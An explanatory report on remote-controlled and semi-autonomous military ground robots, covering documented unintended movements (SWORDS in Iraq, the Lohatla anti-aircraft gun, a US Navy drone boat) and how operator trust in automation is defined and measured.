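# Trust in Remote-Controlled and Semi-Autonomous Military Robots, and How Operators Notice and Stop Unintended Movements

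## Remote-controlled and semi-autonomous military robots

A military ground robot, which armies usually call an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), is a crewless vehicle that soldiers direct from a distance. Most are small, between a suitcase and a golf cart in size. They haul ammunition, retrieve the wounded, lay and clear mines, look inside buildings and, increasingly, carry machine guns. A person commands every movement of a teleoperated robot through a communications link. If the robot is semi-autonomous, the person controls its main activities while software handles some behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles.

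Distance protects the operator of a military robot but makes unintended movements harder to notice and stop. A truck driver feels the truck start to roll, but a robot's operator has to see the movement on a screen, work out whether anyone ordered it, and send a command to stop it. An operator who trusts the robot, meaning they are willing to depend on it when something is at risk, may also watch it less closely. If the robot carries a loaded gun, an unintended movement can kill someone before the operator understands what is happening.

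### The parts of a robot and the path of a command

Shay (2010), in *Pandora's Box*, defines a robot as an electro-mechanical device with three sub-systems: sensors, a processor and actuators. Lisa Shay, a US Army lieutenant colonel, was arguing against armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, but her definitions are sound whether or not one accepts that argument. Sensors supply data about the surroundings. Nearly all robots have a camera, and they may also have a thermal imager for darkness and smoke, a laser or sonar for measuring distance, a microphone, a compass or a satellite-navigation receiver. The processor turns the data into information, for example by computing from a laser reading that a wall is one foot ahead. Actuators, such as drive motors or a claw, move the robot or let it act on things around it. Shay counts a robot as lethally armed only if it has an actuator designed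 to kill, such as a rifle or a grenade launcher, so a bomb-disposal arm that could crush a hand does not qualify.

To drive the robot forward, the operator pushes a stick on the operator control unit, the screen and hand controls she uses to see through the robot's camera and command it. The unit converts the push into a message and sends it by radio. The robot's processor decodes the message and switches current to the motors, which turn the tracks. The processor also sends the camera's video back over the link, and the operator uses it to correct her steering. Each step takes time, and the total delay is called the latency. The operator knows how the robot is moving only from what its sensors send back, unless a drone or a colleague is also watching it.

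An armed robot has at least three parts that can move: the running gear, the turret and the firing mechanism. Each has its own commands, so the gun can turn while the robot stands still.

### Who or what is in control

Shay classifies robot behaviour by who or what controls the actuators. Behaviour is teleoperated if a human controls them using sensor data received over a link, and autonomous if the processor uses the sensor data to control them without human intervention. Semi-autonomous operation lies in between. In her example, an operator drives a robot remotely as usual until it comes within a pre-programmed distance of a wall, say four inches, and the motor stops. The operator can still back the robot up but cannot drive it any closer.

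The wall feature can only block motion in one direction, but it still changes what the operator has to know. When the stick is forward and the robot does not move, the cause could be the wall feature, a jammed track or a dead link, and the picture on the screen might look the same in all three cases.

Shay's terms describe behaviours, and one vehicle has many, so it is useful to discuss a robot's autonomy only function by function. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats autonomy in mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems and managing the machine's own health as separate topics.

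The Droid TW 12.7, a tracked Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun, divides control between its operator and software. The operator can drive it with a tablet or a gamepad, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW*. Software can help search for targets. In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*, a representative of the manufacturer, DevDroid, describes one mode that alerts the operator when anything in the scene moves and another that detects people. The exporter's data sheet, Spetstechnoexport's *Droid TW-12.7*, lists both manual and "AI-assisted automatic targeting". In the unit's accounts of combat, the operator fires the gun. A soldier may therefore drive by hand, let software follow a target and pull the trigger by hand, all within the same minute.

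These descriptions are product literature and leave out how far the software turns the gun by itself. Software that only displays an alert doesn't move the gun, but a turret that tracks a walking man moves continuously without a stick command. An operator who has forgotten which mode is on could easily mistake tracking for a fault, or a fault for tracking.

Driving has gone furthest toward autonomy on unarmed vehicles. In October 2026 a regiment of Ukraine's Khartiia corps sent a logistics robot along a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv sector. The software drove 93% of the route and the operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Another system had travelled the route beforehand, scanning the terrain with lidar, a laser ranging method, to build a three-dimensional model. During the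 mission, the robot's cameras detected the road, its edges and obstacles, and the software chose the manoeuvres, while the operator could alter the route and set a speed for each stretch. The battalion commander, Andrii Kopach, said the operator's role had changed from driver to dispatcher. Unlike a driver, who has just told the robot what to do, a dispatcher has to infer from a plan what it should be doing. The figures come from the unit and cover only one mission, on a route scanned in advance.

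### The people around the machine

Tamar Jacoby, writing for Washington Monthly (2026), watched a night mission with NC-13, a ground-robot strike unit of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade. Three explosive-laden robots, each about three feet long, set off for a Russian bunker some 50 kilometres from the command centre. A team of five ran them: three operators with small joysticks, a navigator, and a commander who called the turns. Each robot's forward camera gave a grainy black-and-white picture of grass and weeds until sunrise. Above each feed, a second screen showed aerial footage that was a day or two old, until live video from an accompanying drone replaced it at dawn. For more than four hours, these low cameras were the team's only live view of what the robots were doing. The mission failed shortly after five in the morning, when a Russian drone hit two of the robots and the blast destroyed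 the third.

Driving and gunnery are separate jobs, even when one soldier does both. Some accounts of the Droid suggest this arrangement by mentioning a single "operator". The driver worries about ditches, mines and whatever is just outside the frame. The gunner needs to know where the barrel points and who is in front of it, often from a magnified or thermal image that shows little of the ground beside the tracks. A soldier doing both jobs has less attention for driving while attending to the gun. A commander with the map and drone picture can more easily notice that a robot has left its route, but has to relay the correction by voice.

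Some people work beside the robot or ride in it. Technicians change batteries and load ammunition, infantrymen unload supplies, and some of the wounded travel inside. Kuzio (2026), in *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, describes a steel capsule that a casualty crawls into, and one evacuation that took three and a half hours over a 35-mile round trip. If the robot lurches or the turret turns, it can hit these people. They see and hear the movement directly rather than over a communications link, so they may well notice it before the operator does. But they cannot see what the operator sees or know which command the operator has just sent, and they may have no control within reach.

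Operators can now sit much farther from their robots than they could when Shay wrote. Concrete, stone and steel weakened the radio signals of the American robots she described, so in towns their operators had to stay within a few dozen yards, sometimes in danger themselves. An operator that close might look directly at the robot. NC-13's robots have a Starlink satellite connection, and a technician told Jacoby that an operator could drive them from New York.

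The number of people needed has changed less. Shay expected each robot to need one operator, plus others for repairs. Sixteen years later, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) likewise notes that these machines do not drastically cut the personnel an army needs, because people operate them remotely. That explains the appeal of the dispatcher model. Kopach's stated aim is for one operator to supervise several vehicles, which would also mean less human attention for each.

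### Armed ground robots in Ukraine

Earlier armed robots barely saw combat. The three SWORDS robots that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007 did not fire a shot during their trial there. Ukraine has fielded far more ground robots, mainly because small attack drones have made the strip behind the front, 20 miles wide in places, nearly impassable for ordinary vehicles.

Ukraine's targets for ground robots have risen so quickly that any single figure soon goes out of date. In March 2025 the defence ministry's procurement chief spoke of sending 15,000 to the front that year, and in January 2026 Kuzio put the 2026 plan at more than 20,000. By April the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wanted to contract 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). President Zelenskyy's goal for the whole year is at least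 50,000, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth*.

Actual contracts covered more than 22,000 robots by July, nearly twice the total for 2025, according to the ministry figures in Censor.NET's *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026). This implies that somewhat over 11,000 were procured in 2025, well under the 15,000 announced. Contracted robots have not necessarily been delivered, and the ministry said only that "thousands" had reached combat units.

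Use has grown just as steeply. Ukrainian units logged 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to ministry data in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 in the first months of the year, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). Units earn points for each successful mission and exchange them for equipment, so the count omits failures and units have a reason to report their successes. NC-13 puts its own success rate at 75%.

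The vast majority of missions are supply runs, and very few involve shooting. In the ministry's July breakdown of contracts, combat platforms come last, after logistics and engineering vehicles. Armed robots are a small part of a large fleet, and the ministry did not publish how many there are.

The Droid family carries a 12.7 mm Browning or a 7.62 mm machine gun with 480 to 1,000 rounds, and can hit people or vehicles up to a kilometre away. Other robots carry grenade launchers, and some are explosives on wheels or tracks. In November 2026 Russian channels claimed that Russian forces had repelled 28 Ukrainian robots near Lyman, 18 of them carrying pairs of anti-tank launchers. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) treats both the number and the outcome as unconfirmed. Russia also has armed robots. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet* summarises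 research that identified 32 Russian models, at least 20 of which have seen combat.

The Ukrainian position is consistently that a human must decide whether to fire. "Only a man can pull the trigger," NC-13's deputy commander told Jacoby. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska gives a practical reason: the army is fighting in places where civilians, including children and the elderly, still live.

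In the best-known case, operators used one Droid TW 12.7 to defend a contested crossroads for 45 days in 2025. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps released video of the defence that December, and ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) relayed the corps' statement that the operators had held the line from a secure shelter with no losses. Aerial drones kept watch. A corps spokesperson told Washington Technology that when the drones confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and opened fire.

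The spokesperson put the operator about 10 kilometres away, while Jacoby puts the operators in a shelter two and a half miles (four kilometres) behind the line, working by radio. The shorter distance fits the robot better, since Spetstechnoexport gives a radius of five kilometres from the control station, with satellite and other links as options. The robot moved up to the crossroads each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. All of this comes from the unit, its parent corps or the manufacturer, who all gain from a success story, and the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) rightly calls it a claim. It seems believable that a remotely operated gun covered a position for weeks, with daily withdrawals, but it is harder to check whether it stopped every attack.

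"Only the UGV system was present at the position," said NC-13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, but a crew serviced the robot away from the position every second day. Each service took about four hours at first and two once the unit had bought more batteries, according to Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026). Over six weeks, soldiers therefore worked within arm's reach of a remotely controlled heavy machine gun about twenty times.

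## What counts as an unintended movement

A technician loading the Droid's machine gun is in danger if the turret swings, whatever the cause. But the cause matters to the operator several kilometres away, because it determines what will stop the movement. Letting go of the stick cancels a mistaken command but won't stop a movement caused by a short circuit. Cutting the power stops a runaway motor, but on a hill it may start the robot rolling.

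An unintended movement is any movement of the vehicle or its weapon that the operator did not mean to happen, whatever the cause. A turret's automatic tracking therefore counts as unintended only if the gunner thinks the tracking is off. A soldier who deliberately drives forward and hits a colleague he had not seen has caused an accident but not an unintended movement.

The narrower term "uncommanded movement" means an unintended movement for which no command was sent. If an operator bumps the wrong stick, the resulting movement is unintended but not uncommanded.

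Who can send a command also matters. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) uses the term "authorized entity" for whatever has immediate control over the machine by design. The guide uses this term because, as autonomy increases, one machine may control another without a human operator. On that view, a navigation program that signals an engine to start has sent a command, just as a soldier using a joystick has.

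### Four kinds of movement, and the failure to stop

The division that follows is the author's own, not a military standard. It sorts unintended movements by what set the machine moving.

Some unintended movements happen without any command, when a loose wire, a cracked solder joint or a stuck relay feeds current to a motor, or when a broken part releases something it should hold. The operator's ordinary controls may not stop the movement, because the fault can lie between the controls and the motor.

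Sometimes a command did reach the machine, but it was the wrong one or the machine processed it incorrectly. The operator may have brushed a stick, picked up the wrong controller or believed the gun controls were driving the tracks. A delayed command can also cause an unintended movement, because "turn left" may be correct when the operator sends it but wrong by the time the robot turns.

Software can also move the machine in ways that its designers planned but the operator does not expect. Examples include automatic tracking and a robot driving back along its route, as programmed, when the radio link drops. Because nothing is broken, the remedy has to be a clearer display, better training or a different design.

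Finally, an outside force can move the machine, even when its motors are switched off. Gravity is the obvious example, but a tow rope, an explosion or the recoil of the robot's own gun could also move it.

Failure to stop on command is a separate problem because the movement may have begun as an intended one. If an operator drives a robot towards a wall and releases the stick but the robot keeps going, the movement is unintended from then on. A dead link, a late message, a welded relay or a slope could be responsible. A robot can also fail to stop after any of the other four causes has started an unintended movement and the operator has noticed it and ordered a halt.

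Investigators could usually separate these causes if they had the machine's records.

| What set the machine moving | Did a person or program send a command? | Did the machine register a command? | Did the motor draw power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command | No | No | Usually |
| Wrong or misread command | Yes, unless the machine mistook interference for one | Yes | Yes |
| Software the operator did not foresee | Perhaps earlier, when someone chose the mode | Yes, from its own software | Yes |
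| Outside force | No | No | No, or too little to hold still |

Two causes can also act in sequence, in which case a single label leaves one of them out. The public hardly ever sees records of unintended movements. For the armed robots that the US Army sent to Iraq, the only public sources are officials' recollections, a company's denials and some trade journalism.

### The SWORDS robots

SWORDS was a TALON bomb-disposal robot with a remote-controlled gun mount bolted on top. *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* (Gilmore, 2006) describes one that was three feet tall, carried an M249 light machine gun and drove at up to 5 mph on two tracks. Foster-Miller, a small Massachusetts company owned by the British firm QinetiQ, made the robot. In January 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 of them to Iraq that spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for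 Iraq*. The Army sent only three, more than two years late.

The delay was for safety reasons, according to an August 2007 Wired article that the blogger jjwiseman (2007) copied in *SWORDS*. The robots occasionally spun out of control, which had been a nuisance when they only handled bombs. Weak signals could also keep orders from reaching a robot for up to eight seconds. A robot still following its previous order at 5 mph would travel nearly 60 feet in that time.

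In the scheme above, an order that arrives eight seconds late counts as a wrong command, even though the operator sent the right one. The developers changed the robot so that it obeyed a command only if it arrived right away. They also required three steps, with physical and electronic safeties, before the gun could fire. They added kill switches so that, in the words of programme manager Michael Zecca, "we can kill the unit if it goes crazy."

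In a comment under jjwiseman's post, a reader called Bruce pointed out that the kill signal has to arrive too. If the robot ignores late commands, it might also ignore a late order to stop. If so, the change would have fixed one kind of unintended movement but made a failure to stop more likely. A robot that halts by itself whenever the signal fades would avoid this problem, but Zecca's published remarks do not cover what SWORDS did when its signal faded.

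#### What Fahey said

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme executive officer for ground combat systems, took questions at the RoboBusiness conference in Pittsburgh. Two reporters in the audience gave somewhat different accounts.

Popular Mechanics quoted Fahey as saying that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", but called this his "understanding", which suggests that he was repeating what others had told him. Danger Room, Wired's defence blog, preserves the passage in *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, in the trade magazine National Defense, paraphrased Fahey more strongly, saying that the turret had moved by itself, without a command.

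The difference in wording affects how the movement is classified. A gun that moved when nobody intended it to could have done so because of a mistaken command, a delayed command or a faulty circuit. Only Magnuson's wording, which is a paraphrase, rules out a command. If his paraphrase is accurate, the movement was uncommanded and probably came from an electrical or mechanical fault that nobody identified publicly.

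According to both reporters, Fahey said the gun never fired when it should not have, and no other account of SWORDS mentions the gun firing by itself. But the turret's movement was apparently enough to make people distrust the robot. "Everybody lost confidence in it," Fahey said in Magnuson's report. He blamed the pace of the project. The Army had developed the robot under an urgent request, which left no time for thorough engineering.

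#### What Foster-Miller said

Cynthia Black, a Foster-Miller spokesperson, told Danger Room, "The whole thing is an urban legend." But she confirmed much of the story, saying there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006.

One unintended movement involved a loose wire, and the company then put redundant wiring on every circuit. Another involved a broken solder joint, and the company then double-soldered everything. In the third, testers left the robot running on a 45-degree hill for two and a half hours. When the motor began to overheat, the robot shut it off and slid back down.

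The wire and the solder joint both look like cases of no command, but even this is uncertain because Black did not say what either was connected to. A bad connection in a power circuit can drive a motor directly. In a signal circuit, it could produce electrical noise that the processor processes as a command, which would make the movement a case of a misread command.

The hill test does not fit into a single category. Black described the robot shutting off an overheating motor to protect it, so it was working as designed until gravity moved it down the hill. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* instead reported a "burnt-out motor", which would make the incident a breakdown.

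A brake that grips when the power goes off would hold a robot on many slopes, though perhaps not on one of 45 degrees, so Gizmodo also seems wrong that little could be done about the hill problem. Black mentioned no repair for it. According to a 2008 essay in the magazine Strange Horizons, the company claimed in a press release that it had fixed all three causes. It also called them "three minor movement issues that were expected", though that description doesn't seem to fit a loose wire.

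Black's list and Fahey's story may describe the same incidents. She did not say which part of the robot moved in the two electrical cases, so the loose wire or broken joint on her list may have caused the gun to swing in the incident he remembered a few years later. If so, the dispute was about whether old faults still mattered after the repairs.

#### The demonstration

A later column makes this solution harder to accept. In *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, written almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson placed the trouble at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. In his account, the chassis rather than the gun moved without a command.

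The robots left in 2007, so a demonstration shortly before that would most likely have come after the 2006 certification. If the column is right, there was a fourth movement and Black's count was wrong. The column also contradicts the company's press release, which denied any recent uncommanded or unexpected movement, in Iraq or anywhere else.

Neither Magnuson nor Foster-Miller is a very reliable source. Magnuson introduced the episode with the words "The story was" and named nobody who had been there. Foster-Miller had a large order at stake, since the Army had a requirement for 80 more robots. It is equally possible that people retelling the incident changed a turret movement into a chassis movement and that the company left out an embarrassing incident. The safest conclusion is that SWORDS moved without a command at least three times, and that no published source shows whether it did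 so after its certification.

Even if the chassis did move at the demonstration, the cause is unclear. Magnuson's description of it moving without the operator commanding it would fit an electrical fault, a stray signal or a slight slope.

The Strange Horizons essay treats stray radio signals as the most likely cause of unintended movements. It cites a 2007 government trial of rescue robots, one of them a TALON, in which radio interference had "serious-to-catastrophic" effects on ten of the fourteen machines. Bomb-disposal teams had also complained that the TALON had no signal-strength indicator, so an operator would not have seen the link weakening. The gun mount needed an authentication code before it would activate, but the essay describes the TALON underneath as a much simpler machine. Interference would therefore explain a moving chassis better than a moving gun. The essay's explanation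 is a guess, however, and it identifies no SWORDS incident caused by interference.

#### Behind the sandbags

Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice-president, told Magnuson in 2008 that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about sending the three robots in Iraq on combat missions and had confined them to fixed positions. He asked why the Army didn't then put the gun on a tripod. According to Magnuson's later column, the battlefield commander gave the order, and sandbags weighed the chassis down. *Gun-toting robots*, another National Defense item, gives "involuntary movements" as one reason for the restriction.

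Sandbags on a chassis stop it from driving off or sliding away, but they do little to stop a turret from turning unless they are stacked high enough to block the barrel. The order therefore makes more sense if the commander was worried about the chassis moving. This supports the story of the demonstration, but only mildly, because keeping the gun in one place also makes it easier to keep people out of the line of fire.

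The public story went further than any of the evidence. Popular Mechanics reported that the Army pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* added, half as a joke, that a robot had apparently tried to aim at its own side. Fahey made neither claim in the words that either reporter published. He wrote to Danger Room that the robot was "still deployed" and that the Army would expand its use of armed robots.

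The Army did not withdraw the robots, but it did not use them as planned. In a statement that Shay reproduces, Duane Gotvald, deputy manager of the military's robotics project office, said the 3rd Infantry Division had used them for surveillance and guard duty. "Some technical issues still remain," he added, and the programme had no funding. Popular Mechanics followed up but could not find out what the issues were, according to Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*. Shay noted in 2010 that the Army had never publicly explained what happened.

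### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

Nobody was hurt in any of the SWORDS incidents, but on 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen at a South African army training centre at Lohatla. The gun was a computerised weapon that swung round when nobody meant it to, though it was not a remote-controlled robot and its crew of four worked right beside it. The blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* called it a robot and raised the possibility of a software glitch.

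Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, described the accident to parliament four days later, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing north at ground targets. The gun at the eastern end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. Then it swung all the way to the left, a quarter turn that pointed it along the line at every other crew, and one barrel fired.

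All eight guns were in manual mode that day, which means the crew aims at the target and then clamps the barrel so that it cannot move sideways. The gun at Lohatla therefore depended on metal parts to keep it pointing north. In electric mode, the barrel moves freely within limits that the crew has entered in the computer.

The army's board of inquiry concluded in January 2008 that one of those parts had failed. According to Semono (2008), the connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun, and the lever that selects hand or motor drive had broken. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, which suggests a weakness in design or maintenance, not just one bad repair. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota accused the manufacturer, which he would not name, of never reporting that failure to South Africa. He said he did not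 know whether the company accepted responsibility.

Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that the board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, disagreed about negligence. He believed that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc and, by his account, also disconnect its electrical and hydraulic systems. Young did not sit on the inquiry and based this on what he called the information at hand. His claim is still compatible with the board's finding, since a broken connection could explain why the gun was able to turn, and missing end-stops would explain why it turned so far.

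The published findings suggest that the gun moved without a command, but they do not establish what force moved it. The broken part was where the crew switches between hand and motor control. If the break left the motor connected, the motor could have turned the gun without a command. If it left the gun connected to neither the motor nor the hand drive, the recoil of a single barrel, pushing to one side of the mount's centre, might have spun the gun, which would make this a case of outside force. Engelbrecht wrote that the mount swung when the crew fired it after the repair, which fits recoil. In Lekota's account the swing came before the burst, which fits recoil less well.

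It is also unclear whether the gun fired by itself. An army spokesman first said that it had jammed and then "opened fire uncontrollably". But this was a live-fire exercise, and the guns were supposed to be shooting. Someone may have been deliberately firing at a target to the north when the barrel swung away from it, in which case only the swing was unintended.

The official figures for the burst cannot all be right. Lekota spoke of 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht of eight shells in two seconds. One barrel of this type fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so it could fire only one or two in an eighth of a second. Lekota's 15 to 20 shots would take about two seconds, which is the duration Engelbrecht gave.

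The duration of the burst matters because somebody may have tried to stop the gun. The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, wrote that an officer had risked her life trying to stop it but failed. They wrote that the gun fired hundreds of shells, until both 250-round magazines were empty. Emptying them would have taken nearly half a minute. If the burst lasted two seconds, she had almost no chance to reach the gun before it stopped firing.

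### The drone boat at Channel Islands Harbor

The dispute in the SWORDS and Lohatla cases is about machines that moved without any command, but in a 2025 US Navy accident, the Navy said that the machine had received one.

On the afternoon of 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the unmanned boat's engine came on. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the unmanned boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy halted the activity for a safety stand-down and added new procedures.

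This was a wrong command, according to the preliminary finding. DefenseScoop asked whether it came from a human or a technical malfunction, and got no answer. A person may have touched the wrong control, which would be an ordinary slip, or a program may have sent the command by mistake, which would still make it a wrong command. But if the software was built to start the engine in those conditions and nobody on the tow knew, the boat did what its designers intended and surprised the people around it.

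Later reports narrowed the cause without firm grounds. In August 2025, David Jeans of Reuters cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The source was anonymous and described two accidents together, so it is hard to know which failures occurred in which accident. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) stated as fact that a human participant had sent the command, which is more than the Navy had said.

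The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026), created a year after the accident, repeats the claim that a mixture of software failures and human error caused it. The entry lists only DefenseScoop's report, which contains no such finding. Its wording matches the Reuters story, so the entry is not an independent source for the cause.

A person could plausibly have sent the command. Whatever its source, the engine was able to respond to it while someone sat in a small boat just ahead. Isolating the engine for the tow would have blocked a command from any source, much as a technician might isolate a turret before loading its gun.

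The other accident Jeans described happened a few weeks later. One drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat struck it at speed and vaulted over its deck. Nobody wanted the collision, but the second boat may have been moving exactly as its operators had ordered, on a course that had been clear until the first boat stopped. Neither Jeans nor The Maritime Executive reported whether anyone told the second boat to stop.

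## What trust in a robot means and how it is measured

Trust in a robot can mean what people think of it or how they act toward it. Anyone measuring trust has to separate the two, because a soldier can think badly of a robot and still use it regularly. When Kevin Fahey said that everybody had lost confidence in the SWORDS robot, he could have been describing an opinion, that soldiers thought it dangerous, or behavior, such as soldiers avoiding it or commanders wanting it kept behind sandbags.

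*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later research follows, defines trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent (a machine or another person) expects it to help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. A technician feeding ammunition into a robot's gun therefore needs to trust the robot, while a soldier watching an unloaded one drive around a fenced yard doesn't. Another common definition describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. For an operator deciding whether to depend on a robot, the two definitions mean nearly the same thing.

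Lee and See treat trust as one step in a sequence from beliefs to behaviour. For example, an operator believes that her robot follows tracks well, feels comfortable about its driving, intends to let it drive, and then lets it drive. The comfortable feeling is trust, and letting the robot drive is reliance. Any step may fail to lead to the next. The operator may trust the software and intend to use it, for instance, but have no time to switch it on.

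### Trust, reliance and orders

Trustworthiness is a property of the robot. A cracked solder joint makes a robot less trustworthy immediately, but its operator's trust will not change until she finds out.

Suppose a platoon leader orders a soldier to send supplies with a robot that the soldier distrusts. The soldier obeys, but he watches the camera feed the whole way and keeps his thumb on the stop button. He is using the robot but hardly relying on it, because reliance means letting the robot act instead of doing or checking the job oneself. His mission count alone would wrongly suggest that he trusts it. For the same reason, the tens of thousands of missions that Ukrainian units log each month are weak evidence of how much the operators trust their robots.

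According to Lee and See, operators tend to choose manual control when they have high confidence in their own skill and low trust in the automation, and tend to choose the automation when the reverse is true. A skilled driver may therefore steer by hand because she thinks, rightly or wrongly, that she drives better, and not because she distrusts the software. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, the experimenters based an automated system on the participants' own behaviour, so that it performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants still had more confidence in themselves.

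A soldier can also trust a robot's driving but not its aiming. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and laboratory studies suggest that people can make such distinctions. When one automatic controller developed a fault, operators lost trust in it but not in similar controllers that worked independently. An armed robot's functions may be less independent. If the tracks and the turret share a radio link and a soldier has seen a delayed command send the robot into a ditch, the soldier has good reason to worry about the gun too.

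Being fond of a robot is also different from trusting its turret to stay still. A crew might grieve for a destroyed robot, paint its name on the replacement, and still refuse to stand in front of the replacement's gun. But Lee and See regard trust as partly emotional, so fondness could make a crew more willing to depend on a robot.

### Calibrated trust

Suppose a robot reaches its destination without help on 95 of 100 road trips and 60 of 100 woodland trips. An operator with calibrated trust expects about 5 failures in every 100 road trips and about 40 in every 100 woodland trips.

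If four-fifths of the trips are on roads, the robot succeeds on 88 of every 100 trips overall. An operator who expects that rate everywhere is right on average but wrong about both roads and woodland. In 100 road trips, she expects 12 failures and gets 5, so she trusts the robot slightly too little. In 100 woodland trips, she expects 12 and gets 40, so she trusts it far too much, which Lee and See call overtrust. Overtrust is the more dangerous error because she may be looking at something else when the robot goes wrong.

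Another operator might expect 85 successes on roads and 80 in woodland. He has noticed that woodland is harder, but his expectation drops by only 5 points while the robot's success rate drops by 35. Lee and See call this poor resolution. They also describe temporal specificity, which here would mean that the operator's trust falls when the robot enters woodland and recovers when it leaves.

Experience alone can mislead an operator for some time. If trips are independent, about six in ten operators who watch ten road trips will see no failures. About one in six who watch ten woodland trips will see at least eight successes, and could reasonably think the robot much better in woodland than it is. Knowing how the software works helps an operator predict failures she has not seen. If she knows that the robot steers by the edges of the road, she can guess that it will struggle when snow covers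 them.

Poorly calibrated trust has caused accidents and waste outside the military. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They call such inappropriate reliance misuse. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake, called disuse, by rejecting automatic controllers that could have helped them.

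An operator needs an accurate idea of how a robot fails as well as how often, because a success rate does not show what happens when the robot fails. If the robot fails by stopping where it is, forty failures in woodland waste time and may lead to the loss of a robot. But even five failures in a hundred on roads are far too many if the robot lurches sideways while a technician is walking beside it.

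### The main questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian, Bisantz and colleagues built the questionnaire for the US Air Force and describe how in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998).

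The twelve statements came from students' ratings of words, and no one operated a machine at any stage. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped to choose 96 words connected with trust, and 120 other students rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Thirty more students then each rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 most relevant words. Jian and colleagues grouped the words into clusters by similarity and wrote the statements from the clusters.

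*Trust in Automation* (2025), a review in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, a collection of robotics questionnaires, points out that the students rated words, while the finished scale consists of statements. It is unclear how the words became statements or whether anyone tested them in that form. The review also notes that the clusters behind the scale seem to match those for trust between people. This may only be a mix-up of captions, because the 1998 text describes "suspicion" as grouping with "mistrust" and "distrust" when people think about machines, which fits the scale but not the chart labeled human-machine.

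To get a single score, researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and add up all the ratings. The total runs from 12 to 84. A soldier who has no strong opinion and marks 4 for every statement scores 48. A soldier who thinks the robot is dependable but is also afraid of it can also score 48, by marking 5 or 6 for each trust statement (38 in total) and 6 for each distrust statement (10 in total after the reversal).

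Jian and colleagues justified the single score on the grounds that trust and distrust are opposites. The more closely the students connected a word with trust, the less they connected it with distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. This result is about the meanings of words, so a person might still both trust and distrust the same machine.

People who have worked with a machine seem to separate trust from distrust. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, combined six US Army studies in which people supervised a simulated vehicle and identified targets with the help of software. The answers fell into two related groups, one for trust and one for distrust, both across all 503 usable questionnaires and when the researchers kept only one from each of 91 people. They had discarded 101 questionnaires for reasons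 such as missing answers, contradictions, the same rating for every statement, or a completion time of under six seconds. Some people evidently did not read the scale's twelve statements carefully when they had to rate them repeatedly.

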